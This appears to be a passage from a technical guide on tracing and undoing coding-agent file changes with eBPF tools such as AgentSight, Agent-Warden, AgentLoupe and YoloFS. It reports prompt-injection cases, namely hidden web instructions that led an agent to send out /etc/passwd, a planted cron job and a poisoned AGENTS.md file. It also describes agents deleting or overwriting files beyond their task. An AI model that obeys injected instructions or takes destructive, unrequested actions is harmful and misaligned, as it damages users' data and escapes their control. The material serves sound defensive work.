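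The tracer records only what happens inside the virtual machine. If a coding agent runs directly on macOS and uses Docker just for its tests, the tracer records the tests but not the agent's own edits or the commands it runs on the Mac, and nothing in the log shows that these are missing. A developer who wants one record of everything has to run the agent inside the virtual machine too.

Containers in the cloud usually share their host's kernel, so a tracer on the host can record what an agent does in them. But the customer often controls only the container, and Tracee normally needs root access, or at least several special permissions, including permission to load eBPF programs. Few providers would give these to a customer whose container shares a machine with other customers' containers, so the provider would have to run the tracer and pass on the events.

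Some hosts restrict kernel modules but allow eBPF. According to Falco's documentation, its kernel module can't be loaded on the locked-down operating system that Google's Kubernetes service uses, but its modern eBPF probe works there.

### Small virtual machines and gVisor

Other sandboxes use software such as Firecracker to give each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A tracer on the host records the program running the virtual machine as it reads and writes a disk image, but not which files the agent changed. To record those changes, the tracer has to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root access could stop it.

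Providers often build these kernels with as few options as possible so they start quickly, and may leave out the options that tracers need. If only BTF is missing, someone with the kernel's debugging symbols can generate a BTF file separately and give it to Tetragon. If the kernel lacks eBPF or the tracing options, the provider has to rebuild it. The command `sudo tetra probe` shows which of Tetragon's optional features a kernel supports.

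gVisor, a sandbox from Google, is harder to trace. It is a program that does much of a kernel's work in user space. When an agent's command opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it before it reaches the host's kernel. InfoQ's *Falco supports gVisor* (2022) explains that neither Falco's kernel module nor its eBPF probe could monitor those calls. A tracer on the host can record the calls that gVisor itself makes, but they don't match the agent's calls one for one, and they name gVisor as the process.

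Engineers from Google and Sysdig worked around this in 2022. gVisor has its own trace points, and Falco 0.32.1 could receive their events through a local socket and apply its rules to them. Falco's developers deprecated this feature in version 0.43 because few people used it and gVisor didn't supply all the information required for Falco's events, and they removed it in version 0.44.

Falco's documentation suggested that users switch to another event source, such as the modern eBPF probe. That keeps Falco running but doesn't restore the events from inside the sandbox. An operator who needs them could stay on an older version of Falco for a while or write a program to receive gVisor's events directly.

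### Testing with known operations

The surest way to find a silent failure is to perform known operations and check that each one appears in the record. Tracer developers already do this. Petruhin's tests run in virtual machines with different kernels. One test opens a connection, makes the machine drop every packet, and checks that the tracer reports the data being resent. Falco's developers compile their modern probe once and copy the test program that contains it to many virtual machines.

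Falco users can also run `event-generator`, whose `suite test` command, available since version 0.13, carries out a list of operations and checks that the expected rules fire. This tests alerts well, but a record for undoing changes also needs the right path, process and result in each event.

The following script covers the most common changes. The developer should have the agent run it with its ordinary shell tool, so that it also tests the tracer's filters and the link to the agent:

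```bash
mkdir trace-test && cd trace-test
echo one > a.txt
echo two > a.txt
mv a.txt b.txt
python3 -c "import mmap
f = open('b.txt', 'r+b')
m = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0)
m[:3] = b'new'"
cp b.txt c.txt
chmod 600 c.txt
truncate -s 0 c.txt
curl -s http://localhost:3000/
rm b.txt c.txt
cd .. && rmdir trace-test
```

The record should show that the second `echo` emptied an existing file, that `a.txt` became `b.txt`, and that Python mapped `b.txt` for shared writing. It should also include the copy, the permission change, the truncation, the connection, both deletions, and the creation and removal of the directory, and it should link every event to the agent.

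If an event is missing, the developer can first check whether the tracer's count of lost events has risen. If it hasn't, they can run the script again with the tracer's filters off. If the event then appears, a filter was probably too narrow. If it is still missing, probably either a hook failed or the tracer doesn't cover that operation.

A successful test covers only the kernel code paths that the script used. Because of partial inlining, a tracer might record a file operation from one program and miss the same operation from another, so the script should include any unusual tools that the agent relies on, such as a 32-bit program or a database that uses io_uring.

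The developer should repeat the test after every update to the kernel, the tracer or the agent. In a cloud sandbox, the provider may change the kernel without notice, so running the script at the start of each session is safer. A new directory name each time distinguishes its events from older ones. If the test fails, the developer can snapshot the project before the agent starts work.

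## AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe: linking effects to an agent's instructions

Even a tracer that always passes this test records only which process made a change and which agent started that process. A kernel event doesn't contain the prompt or the tool call that led to the change.

Suppose a developer gives an agent three instructions: add a payment form, convert `prices.csv` from pounds to pence, and write a sales report. The conversion goes wrong, and the developer wants to undo it without losing the form. Descendants of the same agent process made all the changes, so process lineage alone can't show which instruction led to each change.

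The agent's log lists its tool calls and their times. If the agent runs one command at a time, the developer can usually match each event to the tool call in progress. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn that matching by time is unsafe when work overlaps, for example when two subagents run commands at once or one long-lived process serves several requests. They argue that a wrong link can do more harm than an admitted gap, because it can attribute one agent's change to another. A wrong link can also lead someone undoing a session to undo good work.

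Researchers have built three eBPF tracers that address parts of this problem. AgentSight uses timing and text to infer links between an agent's instructions and their effects. Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe instead mark processes and files, and the marks spread as programs run.

### AgentSight: matching model replies to events

An agent encrypts its traffic to and from the model, so captured packets don't show the prompt. AgentSight reads the text inside the agent's process by attaching eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it. In the OpenSSL library, these are `SSL_write`, which encrypts and sends data, and `SSL_read`, which receives and decrypts it. The eBPF programs attach through uprobes, which are hooks on functions in ordinary programs, so AgentSight needs neither a proxy nor any change to the agent. Models often stream their replies in small pieces, which AgentSight's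 user-space part puts back together.

These functions can be hard to find. Zheng and colleagues explain in the documentation for version 1.0.29 that Claude Code and Node.js programs such as Gemini CLI contain their own copy of the encryption library, so a hook on the system's copy captures nothing. AgentSight's `record` command looks for the copy inside the program. This doesn't work for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Cursor also sends its messages in a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves, so that part of the record is only as complete as those files.

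On the kernel side, AgentSight follows process creation and program launches to build a tree of the agent's descendants, and discards events from other processes before they enter the buffer. It then uses three signals to match a model's reply to the events that follow:

- Lineage: the process descends from the agent.
- Timing: the event occurs soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
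- Shared text: a filename, URL or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a system call.

If the model replies with the command `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`, and 30 milliseconds later the agent starts a shell that opens `.env`, all three signals link the file access to the reply. Many commands give weaker evidence. If the agent waits for its user to approve the command, the shell may start long after the window has closed. If the command is `npm test`, a faulty cleanup step might delete `/home/dev/shop/uploads`, a directory that never appeared in the reply, 40 seconds later. Lineage can still connect the deletion to the right command if the agent started a new shell for that command, because the shell's launch matches the reply. Lineage helps much less if the agent keeps one shell open for all its commands.

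Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". Their evidence is a set of case studies, which show that the links can be right but don't measure how often they are wrong.

The AgentSight paper describes a test in which an agent was asked to download and build a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, which it followed, sending `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the first page request to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model then analyzed the merged record, gave it a high attack score, and reported that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

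Thirty-seven entries are much easier to read than 521, and they may be enough to find where a session went wrong. Undoing the session also requires the individual file events behind each entry, so it is best to keep both versions.

In another case, six agents working on one repository produced 3,153 events, even after events were merged. The agents sometimes blocked one another by locking the same files. With that many agents, several replies can arrive within the same half second, and the timing signal can't be used to identify which of them led to a given event.

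AgentSight's overhead was low. Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9%, and compiling a repository 0.4%. The paper's claim of "less than 3%" refers to the average of the three tasks, and two of them exceeded it. Model response times vary from run to run, so three runs are too few to measure differences this small reliably.

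### Leaving a link out when several processes fit

Wong and Chen's tool, ExecWeave, also joins an agent's log to operating-system events. For each command in the log, it looks for processes that started within three seconds, or within a shorter time if the tool call finishes or the next command begins sooner, and compares their program names and arguments with the command's. It links a process to the tool call only if exactly one fits, and it labels the link as inferred.

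In Wong and Chen's controlled tests, this rule avoided the wrong links made by a version that always chose the nearest process. It failed when the right process was missing from the record and a similar one was present, because ExecWeave then found only one candidate and linked the command to it.

For example, two subagents might both run `pytest`, and the log might give both commands the same timestamp. If the record contains both launches, neither command gets a link because the match is uncertain. If the tracer lost one launch, the other appears to be the only candidate for both commands, so a command can be linked to the wrong launch.

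ExecWeave's standard collector is especially likely to miss launches because it checks the list of running processes at intervals instead of using kernel hooks. In tests with a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 launches when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every 500. An eBPF hook runs at each launch, so it doesn't miss processes that start and end between checks, though its event can still be lost if the buffer is full.

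Wong and Chen suggest that an agent could pass an identifier to its processes, which could replace this guesswork if developers of agents and tools adopted it. AgentCgroup proposes a separate cgroup for each tool call, which could serve this purpose, though it would not help with a process outside the cgroup that later used one of the command's files.

### Agent-Warden: marks that stay with a file

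Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden for effects that pass through a file to another process. It doesn't read prompts or model replies. It marks the agent's process at the start and spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to another program.
2. When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark.
3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process receives the mark.
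4. When a marked process exits, its parent receives the mark.

Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to its inode, so the mark survives a rename. Agent-Warden records the rename as a change of name, not a new data flow.

Each process or file is either marked or not. If an event passes influence from *u* to *v*, the update is:

```
mark(v) = mark(v) OR mark(u)
```

For a write, *u* is the process and *v* is the file. For a read, they are the other way round. Cui and colleagues write the same update for the whole system with a list of all marks, τ, and a matrix, C, that shows the direction of the current event:

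```
τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))
```

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with true and false values, and ∨ means "or". The formula has no term that removes a mark. Agent-Warden updates only the mark that an event affects and never builds the matrix. Its eBPF programs make the update and send a record of the event to user space, where another program assembles the graph.

Agent-Warden can keep process marks in a map indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels but needs care when the kernel reuses an ID. On newer kernels, it can attach each mark to the kernel's structure for the process or inode. The kernel then frees the mark together with that structure.

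Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a file that an agent's script wrote and renamed, and that an unrelated script on the same machine later read:

| Event | What receives the mark |
|---|---|
| The agent (process 1001) starts `agent_task.sh` (1002) | `agent_task.sh` |
| `agent_task.sh` writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | the file's inode |
| `agent_task.sh` starts `mv` (1003), which renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | `mv`; the file keeps its mark |
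| `file_monitor.sh` (1005), which the agent did not start, runs `cat` (1004) | nothing |
| `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | `cat` |
| `cat` exits | `file_monitor.sh` |

The graph therefore connects the monitoring script to the agent, although no chain of parent and child processes links them. It can also connect the monitor's output in `monitor.log` to the agent. Langfuse, which records the steps an agent's software reports, captured the agent's part of the test but nothing the monitor did.

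Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times for each way of storing marks, on both an x86 and an ARM machine. They inspected the graph by hand after each of the 120 runs and found every expected link. This is good evidence that the rules are reliable in a scenario built to exercise them, but the test didn't measure how many misleading links the rules would produce during a day of ordinary development.

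In the overhead test, a program repeated 1,000 times a cycle of launching processes and reading, writing and renaming files. On the ARM machine, both versions of Agent-Warden added 3.5% to the running time. On the x86 machine, they added 0.2% and 1.1%, which is less than the variation between runs.

### Marks that spread too far or disappear

Agent-Warden has a rule for exiting processes because agents often work through short-lived helpers. A helper might read a file, pass the result to its parent and exit before the parent acts on it. Agent-Warden doesn't check whether the parent used the result, so the rule overstates causation, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

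On a machine that a developer shares with an agent, the four rules can link much of the developer's own work to the agent. Suppose the agent wrote `notes.txt`, and the developer types `cat notes.txt` in a separate terminal. The mark passes from the file to `cat`, and to the developer's shell when `cat` exits. Every program the developer then starts from that shell inherits the mark, and so does every file those programs write. If the developer edits a file from that shell an hour later, the record links the edit to the agent.

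A similar problem arises when a helper outlives the process that started it and gets a new parent. The new parent may be systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Cui and colleagues note that the exit link can then lead to systemd instead of the original parent. If systemd kept the mark, services it started later would inherit it.

Marks can also disappear too soon, because a mark attached to an inode lasts only while the kernel keeps that inode in memory. The kernel may drop the inode if memory runs short, and a restart removes all the marks. An agent might write a script on Friday that another program first runs on Monday, and by then the script may have lost its mark. Cui and colleagues suggest saving marks on disk in the file's extended attributes, which would add some overhead, but they have not built this. If Agent-Warden's event log is still available, someone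 can search it for the original write.

Even a correct mark links a change only to the agent. To undo only the price conversion, the developer would have to follow the graph back to a process the agent started, then match that process to a tool call in the agent's log.

### AgentLoupe: a label for each prompt

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does, and combines this with marks that travel through files. An eBPF program searches each outgoing message for keywords that identify a prompt. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the program assigns a new number (`chain_id`) to the thread that sent it.

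The number then spreads as follows:

- A child process inherits its parent's label.
- When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the label under the file's inode.
- A process that later opens or executes the file receives its label.
- When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket, the socket receives the label, and a process that receives the data takes it on.

Each event therefore reaches user space with a label that links it to the text of a prompt, so AgentLoupe doesn't need to infer that link from timing.

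Labels could still spread until everything on the machine was attributed to one prompt. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a new label, even if the process already has one from earlier work. An older label can't replace a newer one, and AgentLoupe blocks labels from another session. It records each blocked transfer as a connection between the two chains, which keeps the history visible without merging them. Users can also make labels expire after a set time or exclude certain files.

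Bao and colleagues sometimes describe the label as belonging to one interaction with the model, but it can cover several. In one of their tests, five interactions shared one chain. An agent typically calls its model again after each command, so a reader can use a label to select everything that followed from "convert the prices" but may not be able to use it to separate the third command from the fourth.

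### A scheduled job that runs an hour later

The main test of AgentLoupe involved cron, a service that Linux machines commonly use to run commands at set times. An attacker got an agent to write a script and add an entry to cron's schedule. Cron later ran the script, which opened a network connection. Much the same sequence occurs when an agent sets up a harmless hourly report.

AgentSight's three signals are poorly suited to this case. Cron starts the script, so its process doesn't descend from the agent's, and AgentSight's kernel filter discards its events. Even without the filter, the events would come an hour later, far outside the 500-millisecond window. Widening the window to an hour would include nearly everything else that happened on the machine in that time. The script's filename might match text in the model's reply, but that wouldn't prove it is the same file.

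AgentLoupe labelled the script and the schedule entry when the agent wrote them. When cron opened and ran the files, the new process and its connection received the label too. The record contained 165 entries and linked the connection back to the original prompt.

In another test, an agent in one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for project guidance. An agent in a later session read the file and ran the command it contained. AgentLoupe gave the sessions separate chains and linked them through the file. The developer of the second session could then see why the agent ran a command that nobody had asked for.

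Bao and colleagues didn't compare AgentLoupe with AgentSight directly in these tests. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both connections, and list a side-by-side test as future work. The argument is sound for the scheduled job, because AgentSight records only the agent's descendant processes.

The rules that make the scheduled job traceable can also produce false links. Cron is a single long-running process that starts everyone's jobs. If it takes on a label when it opens the agent's schedule entry, the jobs it starts later, including a nightly backup unrelated to the agent, may inherit that label. An expiry time would limit the spread, but one shorter than an hour would also remove the link that AgentLoupe was built to preserve.

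Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones. Measuring this would require sessions with a known cause for every change.

They did measure the overhead, using Claude Code on a four-core machine and averaging five runs of each task. One version of AgentLoupe captured messages and events but did not pass labels on:

| Task | No tracer | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels | Full AgentLoupe |
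|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s (+4.5%) | 169.97 s (+1.7%) | 174.65 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s (+2.5%) | 103.49 s (+3.1%) | 108.40 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling | 23.00 s | 23.40 s (+1.7%) | 22.97 s (−0.1%) | 24.78 s (+7.7%) |

Compiling gives the clearest comparison because it involves few calls to the model. Passing labels accounted for nearly all of AgentLoupe's overhead there, about 1.8 seconds. That delay is small enough to accept if a developer expects an agent to leave scheduled jobs or services behind, but probably not worthwhile for an agent that only edits files in one directory.

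### How the three tracers differ

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects it can link | those of the agent and its descendants | also those of processes that read the agent's files | also those of processes that receive its data through sockets |
| Links them to | a model's reply | the agent | a prompt and the model calls that follow from it |
| Likely false links | commands that run at the same time or share text | parents of short-lived processes; readers of shared files | long-running services; readers of shared files |
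| Likely missed links | delayed effects and processes outside the tree | data sent through pipes and sockets; files whose marks have disappeared | files whose labels have expired |

Nobody has measured the error rate of any of the three, so the table shows where to expect mistakes but not how many.

AgentSight is the easiest to use today because it installs with one command and works with several common agents. Its links between effects and instructions should usually be good enough for an agent that runs one command at a time and leaves nothing behind to run later. AgentLoupe's links are more useful for reversing changes because they connect an effect to a prompt, even when the effect is delayed.

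All three also need another tracer to record deletions, which are often the most urgent changes to undo. None of the three papers lists deletion among the operations its tracer records. A developer could use Tetragon to record deletions, then look up each deleting process in AgentLoupe's record by its ID and start time. If AgentLoupe recorded that process's launch with a label, the deletion belongs to the same prompt as the launch.

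### Selecting one instruction and the work that depends on it

With AgentLoupe's record, the developer could find the chain for the price conversion and list the files written by the processes in that chain. Files that the agent changed only for the payment form would have a different label and stay off the list. If both instructions changed `config.yml`, the file's current label would show only the later instruction, so the developer would need to search the recorded writes instead.

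Restoring the prices doesn't correct the totals in the sales report, `report.html`, because the agent's report script read `prices.csv` after the faulty conversion. The script already had the newer label of the report instruction when it opened `prices.csv`, so AgentLoupe would have blocked the older label and recorded a connection between the two chains. The developer can follow that connection to the report and generate it again.

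Such connections are worth looking for before restoring anything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in experiments with files, Git, SQLite and three browsers that recovery depends on later changes as well as on the state saved beforehand.

Security researchers worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that starts from a suspicious file or process and searches a log backwards for the source of an attack. It then searches forwards and marks everything the source may have influenced. Taser reverts the marked changes and tries to keep the rest.

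Taser's main difficulty was shared files. If an ordinary program read a log or password file after the attacker had changed it, Taser marked that program too and could then revert its legitimate work. Goel and colleagues therefore offered five policies. The strictest counted nearly every contact between a process and a file, including reading the file's name or permissions. The loosest ignored all file reads but still counted executing a file. Goel and colleagues found it helpful to run all five and compare the results.

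A Git repository would cause the same problem for an agent's developer. Git keeps a list of tracked files in `.git/index`, which `git add` writes and `git commit` reads. After an agent runs `git add`, a tracer that follows files could link the developer's next commit to the agent, even if the commit contains only the developer's work. Taser let administrators list files that should not pass marks on, and `.git/index` would belong on such a list.

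These exceptions can hide real effects. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), Kim, Wang and colleagues report that Taser wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files, and that exceptions meant to prevent this made it miss parts of attacks. Their own tool, Retro, undoes the unwanted action, then reruns later actions only if the data they used has changed. For example, if an attacker added an account to the password file, Retro need not repeat another user's login, because that user's entry hasn't changed.

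The developer can apply the same test by hand. If the sales report used only the product names in `prices.csv`, and the conversion did not change them, the report needs no repair. Retro slowed programs by 35–127% and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day, so running it all the time would take a lot of processing and storage. It also relies on rerunning programs, which suits a report script but not an agent, whose model may produce different output the second time.

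A false link does much less harm in a list of files to inspect than in a list of files to revert automatically, so it makes sense to require strict evidence for reverting, such as a write by a process that the prompt's own commands started. Looser links, such as a shared file or an exiting helper, can go into a separate list for the developer to check. Labelling inferred links, as ExecWeave does, would make the two kinds of evidence easier to tell apart.

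Some dependencies leave no trace in the kernel. Taser treated a server's work for different network connections as separate, so that one attacker's connection did not mark everyone else's requests. AgentLoupe's new label for each prompt has a similar purpose. But an agent normally carries its conversation from one prompt to the next. It might read the wrong prices while checking the conversion, then use them in a web page half an hour later without reopening `prices.csv`. No kernel event would connect the file to the page.

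Developers can look for this kind of dependency in the conversation log. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces which of an agent's later claims, plans and tool calls relied on a faulty memory. The method keeps any step that has independent support from a trusted source, and repeats the affected steps that matter to the answer. It repairs the agent's memory and answer but can't by itself undo changes outside the agent. A developer could use it to find the tool call that put the wrong prices on the web page, then use a tracer's record to find the files that the call changed.

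## Reversing one agent session from its event record

Once a developer knows which changes an agent made, they still have to reverse them. The following session is a constructed example. An agent asked to tidy up an online shop's project in `/home/dev/shop` runs six commands:

```bash
sed -i 's/timeout: 30/timeout: 5/' config.yml
sort -u emails.csv > emails.csv
mv scripts tools
chmod 755 tools/*
rm -rf uploads
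curl -T emails.csv https://lists.example/emails.csv
```

All six exit with code zero, so the agent's log shows no errors, but the developer wants everything back as it was. Assume that the tracer covered every operation, lost no events and linked each one to the agent. The record would then contain:

| Command | Likely events | Facts in the events | Inverse | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sed -i` | read `config.yml`; create and write a temporary file; rename it to `config.yml` | both names, new inode, bytes written | put the old file back | the old file's contents |
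| `sort` with `>` | open `emails.csv` with the truncate flag; launch `sort`; no writes | path, inode, flags, result | write the old contents back | the old contents |
| `mv` | one rename | both names, flags, result | rename `tools` to `scripts` | nothing, if the rename replaced nothing |
| `chmod` | one permission change per file | path, new mode, result | set each file's old mode | the old modes |
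| `rm -rf` | one deletion per file and directory | names, order, results | create the directories and files again | contents, modes, owners, timestamps |
| `curl -T` | launch `curl`; read `emails.csv`; connect; send data | command line, address, port | another request to the server | what the server did, and its earlier copy |

### What the events are enough to undo

`sed -i` renames a temporary file, say `sedQ4mZ1k`, over `config.yml`. The rename itself removes the old contents, so the record contains no write to the old file and no deletion of it. Renaming the new file back to `sedQ4mZ1k` would leave the project without a `config.yml` rather than restore the old one.

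Running the command line's substitution in reverse may not restore the file. Suppose `config.yml` had set a timeout of 30 seconds for three services and 5 seconds for a health check. After the agent's edit, all four timeouts are 5, and the reversed command would set all four to 30, including the health check's.

As with `.env`, opening `emails.csv` for output empties it, and bash does this before `sort` starts. `sort` then reads an empty file, writes nothing and exits successfully. The only sign of the loss is the truncate flag in one open event.

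The directory rename is the only change that can be reversed from the events alone. Recent versions of GNU `mv` set the flag `RENAME_NOREPLACE`, which makes the kernel refuse the rename if the new name already exists. A successful event with that flag proves that the rename replaced nothing. `sed` doesn't use the flag, because its rename is meant to replace the old file. Even without the flag, renaming a directory is fairly safe, because the kernel lets one directory replace another only if the other is empty.

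The developer should take the new name from the event, not the command line. If a `tools` directory had already existed, `mv` would have moved `scripts` inside it, and the event would show `tools/scripts`.

Suppose `uploads` contained 300 photos in 12 subdirectories. The record would list 313 deletions, and a script could use it to rebuild the 13 directories and 300 empty files. Rebuilding them requires a tracer that resolves full paths, because `rm` deletes files relative to an open directory, and the raw system call may contain only `IMG_0412.jpg` and the directory's descriptor number.

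The connection event for the upload might show the address 203.0.113.20 and port 443. The server may have replaced its mailing list with the empty file, rejected the file, or unsubscribed every customer who wasn't in it. `curl`'s exit code doesn't show which of these happened, because without `-f` it is zero even when the server replies with an error. The server's reply may be in the agent's log, but the best evidence of what the server did with the file is in the server's logs.

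The most promising repair is to restore `emails.csv` and upload it again. Later changes are usually undone first, but here the developer has to restore the local file before undoing the upload. The repair is only partial if the server's list had customers who weren't in the local file, or if the server has already sent "you have been unsubscribed" messages.

### What Falco, Tracee and Tetragon can record

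None of the three main tracers provides this whole record by default. With suitable settings, their events can include:

| Field | Falco | Tracee | Tetragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process identity | process ID, user, command line, ancestors | process ID inside and outside the container, parent, user, namespaces | `exec_id`, command line, user, parent; all ancestors as an option |
| Path | full path, assembled from earlier events | full path from the kernel's own record of the file | full path for open files; some deletions and renames lack the mount point |
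| Inode | for opened files | for opened files, with the device number; not for renames | not in the usual file event |
| Flags | for opens | for opens | if the policy reads that argument |
| Result | the system call's return value | in a separate system call event | the permission verdict, or a return value if the policy hooks the system call |
| Byte counts | if Falco collects `write` | position and size of each write | if the policy hooks `write` |
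| New content | the first 80 bytes of each write by default, if Falco collects `write` | saved copies of written data | the first 4,096 bytes of each write by default, if the policy asks for them |
| Prior content | none | none, unless a program read the file and Tracee saved the data | none; at most a hash |

In this session, Tracee's inode numbers would show that the `config.yml` left by `sed` is a new file. Falco's open events include the flag that reveals the empty mailing list by default. But the lack of prior content affects half of the commands in this session, whichever tracer is used.

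### Why the old contents are missing

The tracer's user-space reader receives the event for `emails.csv` too late to copy the file, so only the eBPF program at the hook could copy it in time. That program has very little memory, and for most of eBPF's history, such programs had no supported way to read a file's contents.

Current kernels let an eBPF program read a file directly through a dynptr, a pointer to data whose size the kernel checks as the program runs. eBPF Docs' *KFunc bpf_dynptr_from_file* describes the function that creates a read-only dynptr for a file, and gives the example of a profiler that looks up function names in an executable. Debian's *file_reader.c*, a test in the Linux 6.19.6 source code, reads 256 kilobytes of a running program's executable this way and checks them against a copy read in user space.

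Reading the file at the LSM hook `file_open` might save the mailing list, because the hook fires before the kernel empties the file. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge branch 'bpf-introduce-file-dynptr'*, a read may have to sleep if the data isn't already in the kernel's cache. Such a read fails in a program that can't sleep, but an LSM program can run in a "sleepable" form that is allowed to wait for the disk.

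A developer would have to choose a hook that runs before `emails.csv` is emptied. The method in the kernel's test would be too late, because it schedules its read for when the process is about to return to user space. The developer would also have to test whether the kernel allows the read at all, since bash opened the file only for writing.

Even after a successful read, the contents are still in the kernel, and sending file contents through a tracer's buffer caused severe event loss in the tests described earlier. An LSM program could block bash from opening the file when the buffer is full, which would protect the file but make the agent's command fail.

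Deletions are harder. `rm` deletes a file by name without opening it, so a hook on the deletion has no open file from which to create a dynptr. `sed` opens the old `config.yml` to read it, and an eBPF program could copy the contents at that point. But the open event doesn't show that `sed` will replace the file, so the tracer would have to copy every file the agent read.

### Old permissions and other small facts

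The old permissions are much easier to save. Suppose `tools` contains `deploy.sh` with mode 755, `seed.py` with 644, and `deploy.key` with 600, which lets only its owner read it. The agent's command sets all three to 755. The kernel calls `security_path_chmod` before each change, while the old mode is still in the file's inode. That mode is two bytes and already in memory, so the eBPF program can add it to the event.

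Tetragon may need no new code to record a file's old mode, because its file events already include a permission string. A policy that hooks `security_path_chmod` should capture the old mode, though this is worth checking on a test file first.

A hook can save other small facts in the same way:

- At a rename, whether the new name already belonged to a file, and that file's inode number.
- At a truncation, the old size, which shows whether the agent emptied a list of 40,000 addresses or a file that was already empty.
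- At a change of ownership, the old owner and group.
- At a deletion or replacement, the number of names (hard links) that the file had.

A replaced file's old contents occasionally survive under another name (a hard link). If the `config.yml` that `sed` replaced had two names, the developer can find the old version by searching for its inode number.

### Tools that keep earlier versions of files

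*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort, and 31% were easy to repair, for example with Git. People are more likely to report a disaster than a minor mistake, so these figures probably overstate how often the damage is permanent. Even so, many users had no copy of what they lost.

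Bui explains that OpenDev keeps two kinds of copy. Its operation log stores a file's contents before each change the agent makes with its own editing tools. An undo command reverses the latest entry. The undo list holds only the latest 50 operations, a limit that Bui says has not caused problems because users rarely go back more than about a dozen. None of the six commands in the session would appear in this log, because they all ran in the shell.

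For shell commands, OpenDev keeps a shadow Git repository, separate from the project's own. At each step that changes files, it runs `git add .` and `git write-tree` to store the state of the project. These snapshots leave out files outside the project and files on the project's ignore list, which in many projects covers uploaded photos and files with customers' addresses. Bui's claim that the snapshots make all filesystem changes reversible is therefore too broad. Undo restores changed files by checking them out from the snapshot, which would bring back `scripts` but wouldn't by itself remove `tools`.

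*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Git in a similar way but lets the agent decide to go back. It commits the project directory to an outside repository after every model call and tool call. To restore a checkpoint, it deletes files that the checkpoint lacks and checks out the rest. It also returns the agent's conversation to the same point and adds a note about what went wrong.

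In a test of 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with AgentRewind and 62.2% without it. When AgentRewind restored only the conversation and not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than without AgentRewind. In that case, the agent's later steps were gone from the conversation, but the changes they had made were still on disk.

These success rates measure finished tasks, not exact restoration. In one task, an agent had to repair a library without changing six deliberately broken test files, but it ran a script that overwrote them. Without AgentRewind, it wrote new broken files that the library correctly rejected, but they didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it restored the original files from a checkpoint, kept its repairs to the library and finished the task.

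According to Zhuang and colleagues, AgentRewind can't undo network requests or restore the state of running processes. It leaves `.env` files and secrets as they are, and it doesn't restore the Git history of a repository at the top of the project. It also loses empty directories and all file permissions except the executable bit. In the example session, even if AgentRewind didn't skip `deploy.key` as a secret, it could restore the file with permissions that let every user read it.

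When a backup is deleted also matters. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a tool that copies the whole project before a risky command such as `sed -i`, then restores the copy if the command fails or deletes it if the exit code is zero. The tool rolled back all 20 failures in its test, but it would have restored nothing in the example session because every command succeeded. Copying a 250-megabyte project also increased package installation time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, a 39% increase, not the 14.5% that the paper reports.

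### YoloFS: a record with the earlier version attached

Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem layer between the agent's commands and the real files. The agent appears to change files as usual, but YoloFS stores the new versions separately and leaves the originals untouched until the user approves the changes. It records each change in a journal, along with a reference to what was at that path before.

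The journal entry for the first command's rename would refer to both the new file from `sed` and the original `config.yml`. When bash truncates `emails.csv`, YoloFS creates a new empty file and keeps the original. For a deletion, YoloFS marks the path as absent without removing the underlying file. These journal entries resemble a tracer's events, but each one points to the file contents, which an eBPF event lacks.

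By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can then go back to an earlier snapshot, but it can't approve its own changes, so the user can still reject them.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, including a deployment script's deletion of the source directory, but the user could still restore the original files. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unwanted changes were easier to notice than they would be after a large build.

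On a series of Linux kernel edits and builds, YoloFS performed about as well as the ordinary Ext4 filesystem, except that it took 3.5 seconds longer to approve more than 100,000 changed files at the end.

From the published designs, the three tools should handle the session as follows:

| Change | OpenDev's shadow repository | AgentRewind | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.yml` | restores it | restores it | restores it |
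| `emails.csv` | restores it unless Git ignores it | restores it | restores it |
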